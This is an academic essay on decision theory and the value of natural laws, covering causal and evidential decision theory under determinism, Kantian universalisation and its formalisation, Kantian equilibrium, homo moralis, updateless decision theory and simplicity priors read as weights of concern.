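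Suppose her credence in L is 0.9 and L's truth is worth 1 to her. She is 0.8 confident that she will give the passer-by his fare, whether or not L is true. She also thinks that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. For L to be true if she gave, L must actually be true and she must actually give, so giving is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Refusing is likewise worth 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so she ought to do whatever she expects to do. If she wanted L to be false instead, giving would be worth 0.28 and refusing 0.82. She ought then to do what she least expects, and as she became confident that she would refuse, giving would start to look better. This advice is absurd, because a bus fare has no bearing on whether L is true.

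### Keeping the laws fixed

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren keep CDT and attribute the problem to the account of counterfactuals. They propose that the scientist needs only two dependency hypotheses, that L is true and that L is false. If L is true, she would be right to endorse it and wrong to deny it, and the reverse holds if L is false. Endorsing L is then worth 0.99 and denying it 0.01. To justify using only these two hypotheses, they need counterfactuals on which L keeps its actual truth value whatever she does, and they offer two ways to get them.

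One way is to allow impossible worlds, following Daniel Nolan. If the scientist in fact endorses L, the closest worlds in which she denies it have the actual past and the actual laws, even though these together rule out her denying it. But an impossible world could also be one in which she both denies L and endorses it, and so wins either way. Williamson and Sandgren therefore treat worlds as less similar to ours the more impossibilities they contain. One impossibility is enough to let her deny L, so worlds in which she also endorses it are further away.

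The other way keeps Lewis's possible worlds but takes the bet to be about the actual world. If L is true here, L would still be true of this world even if the scientist had done otherwise and a small miracle had occurred, so she would lose by denying L. Someone could object by stipulating that the bet is about the laws of whichever world her choice would lead to. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this would not be a genuine decision, because her act would affect which dependency hypothesis held, and "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference". They also doubt that anyone cares about the laws of the world she would end up in.

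That may be true of people who bet on laws, but it seems less true of people who value them. If the pharmacist wants L to hold, she presumably wants it to hold in whatever situation her choice leads to, so L holding only in some other world would not satisfy her. Impossible worlds therefore fit her preferences better. They also restore the indifference result, since giving and refusing are both worth 0.9 again. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, cautions that both repairs give up fairly basic assumptions and need alternative foundations.

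Dorr keeps the laws fixed more simply, by letting the past vary. If Frank had been given a glass of water, L would still have been true, but the positions of some particles would have been slightly different throughout the past. This too restores the law-valuer's indifference. Williamson and Sandgren object that the same problem then arises for the past. In their case Betting on History, a scientist who believes in determinism must endorse or deny the claim that the universe was once in a particular state, and she is almost certain that it was. If the past would have been different had she acted differently, the argument for denying L becomes an argument for denying the claim about the past. Dorr's approach could therefore lead to strange advice for someone who values a particular history, even though it works for someone who values only laws.

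In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow tries to keep both the laws and the initial conditions of the universe fixed by changing how counterfactuals work. Wolfgang Schwarz explains the proposal in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* but is not convinced.

### When the past and the laws settle the act

Keeping both fixed causes a problem in another of Ahmed's cases, Betting on the Past. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a version in which Suzie, who is convinced that determinism is true, can raise or lower her hand. Each action is a bet on a proposition P, which is true if the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determined that she would lower her hand now.

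| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Whether P is true or false, Suzie does $9 better by raising her hand. Since she has no influence over P, CDT recommends raising her hand. But she can know before she chooses that if she raises it, P is false and she loses $1, and if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1.

Williamson and Sandgren admit that their repairs do not help with such cases. They describe a version of Betting on the Laws in which a physicist friend tells the scientist that if L is true, it determines that she will not endorse it. She can therefore endorse L only if it is false, so endorsing it is certain to be a mistake. Yet her credence in L is unchanged, so CDT with the laws fixed still recommends endorsing it. To fix this, they add a rule, Selective Causal Decision Theory, that ignores any outcome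 the agent knows would violate the actual laws. Under this rule, endorsing L is worth 0 and denying it is worth 0.01.

Better counterfactuals alone would not remove the difficulty. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, the past and the laws are each outside our control, but together they can entail what we do, so we cannot hold both fixed and vary the choice. Elga turned this into a short proof about every theory that values an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it, including EDT and the usual forms of CDT.

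Let D be a deterministic law in which the agent has a credence above 1/2. She endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was one that, given D, leads to her raising her hand. Elga considers two problems. In one, she wants only to be right about D, so it seems she should raise her hand. In the other, she gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for not raising her hand. This is like Newcomb's problem, so a causal decision theorist will say that she should take the bonus, however large the prize. The two verdicts conflict:

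1. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true. On the supposition that she raises it, D is therefore at most as probable as H.
2. H must be at most as probable on the supposition that she raises her hand as on the supposition that she does not. Otherwise, a large enough prize would make raising it the better choice in the second problem.
3. If she does not raise her hand and H is true, D must be false. On the supposition that she does not raise it, H is therefore at most as probable as D's being false.

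So endorsing D is no more likely to make her right than denying it, which contradicts the verdict about the first problem. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends causal decision theory against this dilemma by emphasising that laws serve as predictors of what we do.

Kment gives up the causal verdict in cases like the second problem. He evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that the decision does not affect, including the past and the laws. His theory agrees with EDT if the agent is certain that these facts settle what she will do, and with CDT if she is certain that they leave it open. On his theory, Suzie should lower her hand.

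The theory has the strange consequence that the pharmacist needs a view about whether giving is a matter of chance before she can decide about a bus fare. If she thinks it is, she should refuse, since giving is worth 0.4 and refusing 0.5. But if she thinks that G works by ensuring that 90 per cent of people in her position have a past that makes them give, and that the figure without G is 30 per cent, then she should give, since giving is worth 0.65 and refusing 0.125. Her credences about G and about her own act are the same in both cases.

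Kment's theory can also require an agent to bet against a law she thinks is probably true. In one of his examples, the agent has these credences:

| Hypothesis | Credence |
|---|---|
| L is true and, with the past, determines that she will deny it | 0.6 |
| L is true and, with the past, determines that she will assert it | 0.1 |
| L is false and there is a 1/7 chance that she will assert it | 0.3 |

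To evaluate asserting L, she sets aside the hypothesis that rules out asserting L, so her probability of being right is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. To evaluate denying L, she sets aside the hypothesis that she will assert it, so her probability of being right is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. She should therefore deny L, although she is 70 per cent confident in it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. But it seems a serious drawback that, because neither act in his example is evidence for or against L, after denying L she will still be 70 per cent confident that she was wrong.

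### Helping to make the laws

If laws only summarise events, the pharmacist may be able to affect them, because her own acts are among those events. Elga mentions that Adam Bales has some sympathy for rejecting the usual verdict on Betting on the Laws for this reason. The fullest discussion of whether we can affect the laws comes from the debate about free will. In his Consequence Argument, Peter van Inwagen claims that if determinism is true, our acts are not up to us, because they follow from the distant past and the laws, neither of which is up to us.

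Beebee and Mele, in *Humean Compatibilism*, reply that someone who accepts the summary view can deny that the laws are not up to us. Suppose Fred will eat toast tomorrow. The truth of this does not take away his ability to skip breakfast. On the summary view, a law that entails he will eat toast does so partly because it describes what he will do, so it need not take away that ability either. If he skipped breakfast, the laws would be slightly different.

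Loew and Hüttemann (2022), in *Are we free to make the laws?*, find a gap in this argument. Some facts about the future do limit what Fred can do. If his flight will be cancelled and he has no other way to reach a conference in time, he cannot get there. The cancellation limits him because it is not up to him, so Beebee and Mele need to show that the laws are up to him, as his breakfast is.

Loew and Hüttemann offer a different argument, based on what makes a law true. Suppose a law states that you raise your hand after every state of a certain kind, and there are three such states in history. Each hand-raising helps make the law true, and if we removed any one of them but kept the rest of history the same, the law would be false. In the same way, a vote for a candidate helps make her the winner, and makes a difference if she wins by one. They argue that if such a difference-making fact is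 up to you, then so is whatever it helps make true. So if our acts are up to us, the deterministic laws that cover them are too. Someone who believes in governing laws can reject this, because on that view our acts do not make the laws true. *Humean Laws, Humean-law Compatibilism, and the Consequence Argument* disputes whether the summary view gives its defenders any special advantage against arguments like van Inwagen's.

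This matters to the pharmacist if a law rules out an act entirely. Let N be the law that nobody in her position ever gives. Her credence in N is 0.4, and she values N's being false at 1 and giving at −0.1. If N is false, she has a 0.5 chance of giving, and other people give too, so N would be false even if she did not give.

| | Give | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| CDT, with N governing and held fixed | 0.5 | 0.6 |
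| CDT, with N a summary | 0.9 | 0.6 |

If N only summarises what people do, her gift ensures that it is false, so she has a reason to give under causal decision theory. She has no such reason if N governs what people do and she holds it fixed. What she should do under causal decision theory therefore depends on what laws are. Under EDT it does not, because a gift proves that N is false on either view.

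The middle row includes an impossible outcome, in which the pharmacist gives even though N holds. Both Selective Causal Decision Theory and Kment's theory exclude this outcome, which raises the value of giving to 0.9 even if N governs. Kment's theory is harder to reconcile with the summary view. He takes the laws to be unaffected by our decisions, but he also counts making something true as a way of affecting it. These two claims conflict if the pharmacist's act helps to make a law true.

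If people have control over laws, it may seem that they could also move faster than light, even though a law forbids it. Beebee and Mele accept that, in one sense, Fred is able to move his arm faster than light, because nothing in the past rules it out. But they distinguish this from a stronger ability, which he has only if he would succeed if he decided to do it. Fred lacks the stronger ability, because he would fail however firmly he decided. The pharmacist does have the stronger ability to give, because she would hand over the money if she decided to. Loew and Hüttemann avoid the problem in another way, because their argument shows only that laws do not take away abilities we already have reason to think we have.

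The pharmacist has far less control over a law like G, which no single act can refute. Suppose that 1,000 people will ever be in her position, and that G is part of the best summary if enough of them give. Her gift matters only if the number of other givers is exactly one short of enough. If she thinks every number of other givers from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the probability of this is 1/1,000, so giving gains her 0.001 in expected value and loses her 0.1. Under CDT, giving would be worthwhile only if fewer than ten people were ever in her position, unless she could regard her choice as also settling what the others do.

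## Can an agent treat its own choice as a law?

Suppose the pharmacist treats her decision about the bus fare as determining what all 1,000 people in her position do. If they all give, law G holds, which is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to her. If they all refuse, G fails, which is worth 0, so she gives. She doesn't have this power over other people, but Immanuel Kant thought everyone should choose as if they had it.

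### Kant's two tests

In *On Moral Principles*, an extract from his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant tells us to act as if the maxim of our action "were to become by thy will a Universal Law of Nature". A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, such as "I will do this act for this purpose". The law here is a regularity in which everyone with the same purpose does the same kind of act.

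In Kant's best-known example, a man who needs money considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he never can. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises. It would then be impossible to make the promise or to get a loan by making it. Kant concludes that the maxim contradicts itself as a universal law, which philosophers call a contradiction in conception.

Another man is well off and decides never to help anyone. Kant accepts that the human race could survive under a law like that, and might even do better than it does now, when people praise sympathy but cheat when they can. But the man cannot will the law, because he will sometimes need help himself and the law would deprive him of it. This is a contradiction in the will. A maxim that fails the first test breaks a strict duty, while one that fails only the second breaks a looser duty, which leaves us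 some choice about whom to help and how much.

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had found no contradiction in either case, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone acting that way. If Mill is right, Kant's agent values outcomes, but those of general practices rather than single acts. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that on Mill's reading the word "contradiction" has no function in Kant's argument. We could give it one by defining a rational person as one who opposes bad consequences, but Kant would then be assuming the link between reason and morality that he wants to prove.

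On Korsgaard's reading, an immoral maxim defeats its own purpose when everyone acts on it. The borrower intends to get money by promising, but he also wills a world in which promising would not get him money. He need not think that a world with promises is better than one without. Hegel had objected that a society can lack a practice such as deposits or promises without contradiction. Korsgaard answers that the borrower himself needs the practice, because he plans to use it.

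This reading also rules out some violence. If everyone murdered their rivals for jobs, a murderer could not count on living to keep the job. But Korsgaard admits that it does not rule out killing for revenge, because the avenger wants only his enemy's death, which he can still achieve if everyone kills for revenge.

The first test also permits more than one might expect in the dispensary case. Suppose the pharmacist announces a fair toss but secretly fixes it for Ann, so that Bo will accept the result. If every pharmacist did this, patients would stop trusting tosses, so her maxim fails. Now suppose she openly gives Ann every dose to keep Ann well. That still works if every pharmacist openly favours one patient, so the maxim seems to pass, although the resulting law is R. Someone who prefers E to R objects to the open favouritism as well as the trick. The second test might rule out favouritism,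 because the pharmacist may one day be a patient in Bo's position, but her reason for rejecting it would then be that the law could frustrate her own purposes.

On this reading, Kant's agent is a rule-follower. The universal law appears only in a thought experiment, and she has to obey the resulting rule whether or not anyone else does. Kant held that you may not lie even to a murderer whose intended victim is hiding in your house, whereas someone who wanted honesty to prevail would at least ask whether one lie might prevent others.

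### The tests as a logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns Korsgaard's reading into a formal system, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. The aim is to let a machine evaluate acts without a list of forbidden ones. Formulas in the logic can state that an agent does something, that she wills something, that an act causes a result, or that she acts for a purpose. Four of its rules matter most here:

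- An agent who wills something does not will its opposite.
- If one thing entails another, an agent who wills the first also wills the second.
- An agent who acts for a purpose must take her act to be a cause of it.
- An agent has to be alive to will anything.

To universalise a maxim, Olson replaces the names in it with variables. Karli's maxim is to make a false promise to Jan in order to get money for travel. The corresponding law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Her maxim is permissible if and only if she can will both the maxim and the law without contradiction, given a set of background facts. The proof that she cannot runs as follows:

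1. Someone other than Karli also wills to have travel money. Under the universal law, that person makes a false promise.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. In the world that Karli wills, therefore, nobody believes them.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. Karli therefore wills that her promise to Jan will not cause her to get the money.
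4. In acting on her maxim, she also wills that it will.

Olson defines a contradiction in conception as one in which the agent wills both that her act causes its purpose and that it does not. In a contradiction in the will, she wills both that a requirement for willing is met and that it is not. Olson's example is Karli, whose maxim is never to help others so that she has time for leisure. Under the universal law, nobody helps Karli. Given the background fact that nobody stays alive without help, Karli wills that she is not alive, but she has to be alive to will anything.

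The proof about promising is flawed because the background fact in step 2 is so strong that the proof doesn't need the universal law. Karli's own false promise is enough to stop everyone from believing promises, so the contradiction follows even if nobody copies her. On Korsgaard's reading, however, her promise is wrong because it succeeds only as an exception. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches, that "all" and "some" cannot express this, and that the logic will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

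The logic also requires a good deal of information about causes and purposes. Its only condition on "causes" is that if an act causes a result and someone does the act, the result is true. Standard accounts of causation require more. Including purposes allows the logic to distinguish a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life from a murderer with a knife, since cutting remains a way to save lives when every surgeon does it. But someone has to supply the maxim, and Olson concedes that a murder described as "destroying a collection of cells" might pass. Olson also leaves the circumstances of an act out of the maxim, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

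The system has no credences or utilities, so it has no way to represent a preference for one law over another. Karli wills the universal law only as a step in the test. The logic has no measure of whether she would be better or worse off if false promising did become universal.

### Kantian equilibrium

Economists who borrow from Kant have mostly dropped the contradictions and asked how well each person would do if everyone acted alike. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution to a game, no player would gain by changing her own act while the others keep to theirs. The economist John Roemer (2010) defines a Kantian equilibrium as one in which no player would like everyone to change their contributions by the same factor. In the notation of Roemer (2018), if the players contribute *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ and player *i*'s payoff function is *V*ᵢ, then for every player

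*V*ᵢ(*rE*₁, …, *rE*ₙ) is highest at *r* = 1.

Suppose two pharmacists share a free clinic. Each hour that either of them works adds 1 to both of their payoffs, and working *x* hours subtracts *x*²/2 from the worker's own payoff. In the Nash equilibrium, they work one hour each and get 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 each. This is not a Kantian equilibrium, because both would prefer to double everyone's hours and get 4 − 2 = 2 each. Two hours each is a Kantian equilibrium, because multiplying everyone's hours by *r* then gives each of them 4*r* − 2*r*², which is highest at *r* = 1. Either of them could still get 2.5 by working only one hour while the other works two, but Kantian players don't consider changing only their own hours.

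Roemer proves that in games where contributions always help the other players or always harm them, Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The version with a common factor has one exception, where neither pharmacist works. This is also an equilibrium, because multiplying zero hours by any number gives zero.

The pharmacists value only outcomes. Their payoffs depend only on hours worked, as in the Nash equilibrium, and a contract for two hours each would suit them just as well. Maniquet describes agents who follow Roemer's principle as maximising their own welfare on the assumption that everyone in society will choose a similar action, and only that assumption comes from Kant.

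It is often unclear which actions count as similar. In a symmetric game, each player can ask which single act she would like everyone to do. Players with different preferences will usually give different answers, which is why Roemer turns to common factors. Grillo (2026), in *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas*, proposes instead that different players' acts are alike if together they divide the gains from cooperation equally or proportionally. Unlike other theories of this kind, this guarantees that everyone does at least as well as in the Nash equilibrium and that someone does better. But it makes outcomes even more important, since they now determine which acts fall under the same law.

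### A mixture of selfishness and morality

Roemer's players universalise completely. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe agents who may do so only in part. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff to someone who plays *x* against a partner who plays *y*. The agent they call *homo moralis* has the utility function

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

The first term is her actual payoff, and the second is the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does. The weight κ, which lies between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. When κ is 0, she is the selfish agent of economics textbooks. When κ is 1, she does whatever would be best if everyone did it, regardless of what her partner does.

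In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. The utilities of *homo moralis* are then:

| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3κ | 3 |
| She defects | 1 | 5 − 4κ |

She cooperates with a defector if κ is greater than 1/3, but with a cooperator only if κ is greater than 1/2. So at κ = 0.4, she does the opposite of what the other player does. This is because the hypothetical part of her utility favours cooperation by the same amount in both cases, but defecting gains her 2 in actual payoff against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector.

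These thresholds assume that she must choose one act or the other. Alger and Weibull also let her randomise. Two people with the same κ then both defect if κ is at most 1/4 and both cooperate if it is at least 2/3. Between those values, each cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 2/3 when κ is 1/2.

Alger and Weibull's main result concerns which values would survive natural selection. Imagine a large population in which everyone has the same values and plays *x*, until a few mutants appear who play *y*. Let σ be the probability that a mutant's partner is another mutant, when mutants are very rare. The average payoff to mutants is then

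(1 − σ) × π(*y*, *x*) + σ × π(*y*, *y*).

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ equal to σ. Alger and Weibull prove that residents who maximise it are evolutionarily stable against every type that would behave differently. They also prove that residents who settle on a single strategy are vulnerable to some mutant if *homo moralis* with κ = σ would not play that strategy against her own kind.

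The theorem assumes that people meet in pairs, cannot choose their partners, and do not know each other's values. Everyone plays an equilibrium given the mix of types in the population, and payoffs determine which types spread. The stability half of the theorem requires *homo moralis* to have a unique best reply to her own equilibrium strategies. The instability half requires a wide enough range of possible mutants, including, for each strategy, one that always plays it.

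If partners meet entirely at random, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable. For siblings who each take their values from one parent at random, σ is 1/2. Alger and Weibull also consider business graduates who form two-person partnerships. If a new course changes the ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, σ is about 0.2, which is too low to produce any cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma above.

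Selection favours *homo moralis* because of the payoffs that mutants actually get from meeting each other. But an individual *homo moralis* gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted as she does, even when she knows that her partner will not. A fully Kantian visitor (κ = 1) can therefore be less welcome than a selfish one. In an example that Alger and Weibull credit to Ariel Rubinstein, two people get nothing if they choose the same act. If they choose differently, the one who chooses the first act gets 2 and the other gets 1. Everyone in a certain country chooses the first act. A selfish visitor chooses the second, so she gets 1 and her host gets 2. A fully Kantian visitor tosses a fair coin, because that would be best if everyone did it. On average, she gets 0.5 and her host gets 1.

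This visitor comes closer to valuing a law than Roemer's players do. She violates preference actualism, because how much she values an actual result depends on what she would have got if her partner had acted as she did. But she judges the hypothetical law only by its payoff and doesn't care whether any such law actually holds.

But the payoff π need not be money or offspring, so the pharmacist can include the value of G in it. Under causal decision theory, giving the bus fare was a net loss of 0.099. If everyone in her position acted alike, giving would be better than refusing by 0.9. If we extend Alger and Weibull's formula from pairs to 1,000 people, she should give when κ is above 0.099/0.999, which is just under 0.1. A fairly small degree of morality therefore gives a law-valuer a reason to act that causal decision theory alone does not. The value she places on the law is part of π,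 and κ affects only how she pursues the law.

### Choosing a policy

Updateless decision theory also has the agent choose something more general than a single act. She chooses the policy that was best before she learned anything. If other people choose by the same procedure, her policy describes what they do as well. How widely it applies depends on how many people actually choose as she does, which is not true of Kant's universal law.

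Suppose that G requires 600 givers among the 1,000, that *n* people including the pharmacist choose by the same procedure, and that she thinks every number of givers among the rest is equally likely. The probability that her group's choice decides whether G holds is *n*/(1,001 − *n*). At *n* = 91 this is 0.1, the value she loses by giving, so she should give if *n* is greater than 91. Kant would ask her to imagine all 1,000 giving even if nobody else reasons as she does.

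An updateless agent will also follow its policy when doing so no longer brings any benefit. The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's Counterfactual Mugging, which is the main case in *UDT agents as deontologists*. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid $100 had it landed tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had an expected value of zero. Under UDT, you should therefore pay, although you know you will get nothing for it.

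Someone who expected to profit from an agent's choices would have an obvious reason to build it to pay. The forum post describes three ways the agent itself might think about handing over the money. It might regard all the possible worlds as equally real, or it might believe that only one is actual but still care about the others. On the third, rule-following reading, the agent cares only about the actual world, and there only about whether its act scores highest on its builders' fixed function. The probabilities in that function then no longer express what the agent believes. The agent loses $100 by paying, but it has done the right thing, which is all it wants.

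The post takes this idea further with a True Counterfactual Mugging, in which Omega asks the agent to give up utility instead of money. The deontological agent cannot comply. It always does whatever scores highest on its function, and that score is all the utility it can have, so it always lives in the best of all possible worlds. One commenter replied that this makes the correct decision trivial. It also makes the agent very different from a law-valuer, since a pharmacist who values E can act perfectly and still be disappointed if R is the law.

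Other commenters doubted that the reading explains anything. One wrote that it puts the whole agent in an opaque box and labels the box an approved way to compute. The post defends the reading by comparing it to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a way of making sense of behaviour without claiming to describe what goes on inside. That reasonably answers the complaint about the box, but it means that the reading cannot settle what an updateless agent values.

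A more useful reply separates how an agent chooses from what it cares about. The commenter who made it imagined an agent that always takes the first option offered but reacts to the results as a human would. In Newcomb's problem, its choice would depend on the order in which someone described the boxes, but it would still be happy to find the million. An updateless agent can likewise have whatever preferences its builders give it. If they make it care about doses, its policy is a means to doses. It can use the same procedure if they make it care about which law governs the dispensaries. It would then skip today's toss to get E adopted in ten other dispensaries, which a rule-follower would refuse to do.

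## Can belief in a law be told apart from caring about it?

To choose a policy before seeing any evidence, an updateless agent needs a prior, which is a set of weights on all the ways the world might be. Most people would call these weights beliefs. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai considers four things they could mean:

- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
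- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some possible worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each one.

Dai thinks all of these readings make the weights arbitrary. A prior should express total ignorance, but any set of weights favours some worlds over others. He leans towards the fourth reading because people's values can be arbitrary. If he is right, expecting Law E to hold and caring more about what happens under E could be the same attitude.

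### Eight times as probable or eight times as important

The best-known prior over laws comes from Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction in which every hypothesis is a computer program. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, explains that shorter programs get more weight, which is a way of making Occam's razor precise. In a simple version, each extra bit (a 0 or 1 in the program) halves the weight. (Matolcsi makes the weights fall slightly faster, because otherwise the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite.)

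Suppose the law of one world, E, takes 10 bits to describe, and the law of another, R, takes 13 because it has to pick out Ann. The worlds' weights are 2⁻¹⁰ = 1/1,024 and 2⁻¹³ = 1/8,192, so the first world gets eight times the weight of the second. Realistic laws would take far more bits.

The pharmacist can sign a supply contract that gives her patients one extra dose if E holds but five fewer if R holds. If she believes exactly one of the two worlds is real, her credences are 8/9 in E and 1/9 in R. Another pharmacist thinks both worlds are real, but she cares eight times as much about a dose in the 10-bit world as about a dose in the other.

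| | Weight on E | Weight on R | Value of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 8/9 | 1/9 | 8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 5 = 1/3 |
| Carer | 8 | 1 | 8 × 1 − 1 × 5 = 3 |

Both sign. The carer's figure is nine times the believer's for every contract of this kind, so they always make the same choice.

Evidence does not distinguish the believer from the carer either. Suppose Ann gets the first three doses, an outcome with a chance of 1/8 under E and 1 under R. The believer's odds on E fall from 8:1 to 1:1. The carer cares about each world as much as before, but a policy for what to do after three doses for Ann now affects only an eighth of her concern for the E world. Since 8 × 1/8 = 1, she too gives the laws equal weight when she decides what to do next. The law-valuer and the dose-counter who agreed about every bet also traded credence for utility, but only between two laws, whereas the trade here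 covers every law that anyone could write down.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant accepts the caring interpretation for all probabilities. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, he says that if a coin has a 90 per cent chance of landing heads, he cares nine times as much about the futures with heads as about those with tails. This seems to imply that people with different beliefs are never wrong and only care about different futures, although Garrabrant argues that it does not. Matolcsi gives an example that shows why the implication would be hard to accept, in which someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room. We would not normally treat this as a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla to chocolate.

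### Caring about mathematics itself

Garrabrant also defends his view in a dialogue in which one speaker tests the other's concern for some imaginary creatures. The creatures have evolved in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes by a simple fixed rule, and one of them has invented a device that could destroy their universe. The second speaker hopes they survive, even after learning that nobody will ever see the result. He still hopes so when he hears that the simulation has been cancelled, because he cares about what the rule would produce if someone ran it for long enough.

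Then he learns that the creatures' rule takes millions of bits to describe. He still hopes they survive, "but not nearly as much", because he finds simple things more important and more beautiful. He says this preference gives him everything a simplicity prior would. He prepares for simple things to happen because his acts matter more to him in worlds where such things happen. He sees no need to claim that those worlds are also more likely, and he doubts that "existence" means anything.

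The speaker has another preference that his weights do not capture. Even if our universe were the only thing that existed, he would want the laws of mathematics to let creatures with long, happy lives arise from simple beginnings. This makes him a law-valuer in a very strong sense, since he cares what follows from a law that nothing obeys. The preference can hardly affect his choices, because mathematics is the same whatever he does. In the same way, the pharmacist who assigned 3 to E's being in force added the same amount to the value of every act. The one exception the speaker mentions is his "own little piece of mathematics", the output of his decision procedure.

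### Do people care that much about simplicity?

Benja Fallenstein, writing as Benya (2014), replied to the dialogue in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. Fallenstein agrees that the most reasonable hypothesis is that all mathematically possible worlds exist, none more than another. Fallenstein also cares more about simple worlds, but doubts that this concern halves with each added bit of complexity.

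Benya considers a case in which everyone on Earth hears a voice announce that all these worlds exist equally. One plan is to act, until something like this happens, as if there might be a real difference between existing and not existing, and to spend time trying to understand it. After one such obviously disorderly event, the plan is to act on the view that there is no difference. If describing the event takes 100 extra bits, a strict simplicity weighting multiplies the importance of worlds that contain it by 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one part in 10³⁰. What anyone does after hearing the voice would then hardly matter, and the plan would be silly. But the plan seems rather good to Benya, because a simple world with one strange event added matters nearly as much as the simple world alone.

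Benya also separates belief from concern, which was not possible with the pharmacists' contract. There are many more complicated worlds that look simple than worlds that really are simple. In one complicated world, for example, the laws of physics are just as we think, except that something intervened long ago to make orchids evolve. If all these worlds exist equally, Benya thinks ours is probably not simple, but it could still be best for everyone to act as if it were, for the sake of the people in simple worlds. We would then believe that our world is probably complicated while caring more about simple ones, and only the caring would affect what we do.

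Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that this method could rescue any theory. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, and that the universe is so large that everything possible happens somewhere, could defend the belief by saying that they care most about the copies of themselves who live near such teapots. Kokotajlo also imagined two groups of scientists with different simplicity priors who expect different results from a particle collider. The group whose expectation failed could say that it had made no prediction and had turned out to live in a world it cared less about. Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between his position and the teapot believer's, and compared his preference for simple worlds to the conviction that killing is bad. His position is consistent, but it gives up the idea that an experiment can show that a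 scientist is wrong about a law.

Garrabrant had a better answer to the objection that his weights are unfair to people in complicated worlds. With infinitely many worlds, "care about them all equally" has no clear meaning without a way to measure them. He suggested treating each world as an infinite string of bits, made up of a program followed by random bits. One string in 1,024 begins with a given 10-bit program, and one in 8,192 with a given 13-bit program. Someone who cares equally about every string will therefore care eight times as much about the shorter program.

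Dai's comment on Benya's post gives a different reason why people's concern might look simplicity-weighted. A brain holds finite information, so it can store only a weighting that has a finite description. Solomonoff's prior already includes every computable weighting, each with a share that shrinks as its description gets longer. A weighting that takes 20 bits to describe can therefore give no world more than about 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the weight that Solomonoff's prior gives it. Dai concludes that simplicity may only limit how people can distribute their concern, and he is wary of saying that anyone should care more about simple worlds.

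Another commenter asked Dai why, if the weights are only values, people do not care only about worlds where everything goes well for them. Dai replied that people do not have such values. He asked whether the commenter would start buying lottery tickets after hearing a conclusive proof that all possible worlds are real. If not, he suggested, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds. But someone could also refuse to buy tickets because they believe they will lose, so the test does not favour Dai's reading over the ordinary one.

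Matolcsi agrees that the weights express concern but thinks simplicity accounts for only about 0.1 per cent of his concern. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he says he could just as well give a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic possible world, 1/4 to the next most dramatic, and so on. If a voice from a burning bush told him the world was designed for justice, he would not want to reply that he had already decided to care only about mathematically simple worlds.

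He still acts mostly as if the world obeys simple laws. A very dramatic world would probably have dragons that ignored gravity, while in ours everything falls at the same rate. Since he sees an orderly world, he thinks his acts have little effect on the dramatic ones. After several such adjustments, he estimates that 99 per cent of his influence on what he values comes through simple worlds, though he admits he made up the numbers. So observation can direct an agent's efforts even if it never changes what the agent cares about.

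### Utilities for every possible universe

An agent that cares about all possible worlds needs a utility function that applies to all of them. Vanessa Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* represents each universe as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and averages a bounded utility function over these sequences, using Solomonoff's weights. Her example is an agent that wants to maximize the number of gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life.

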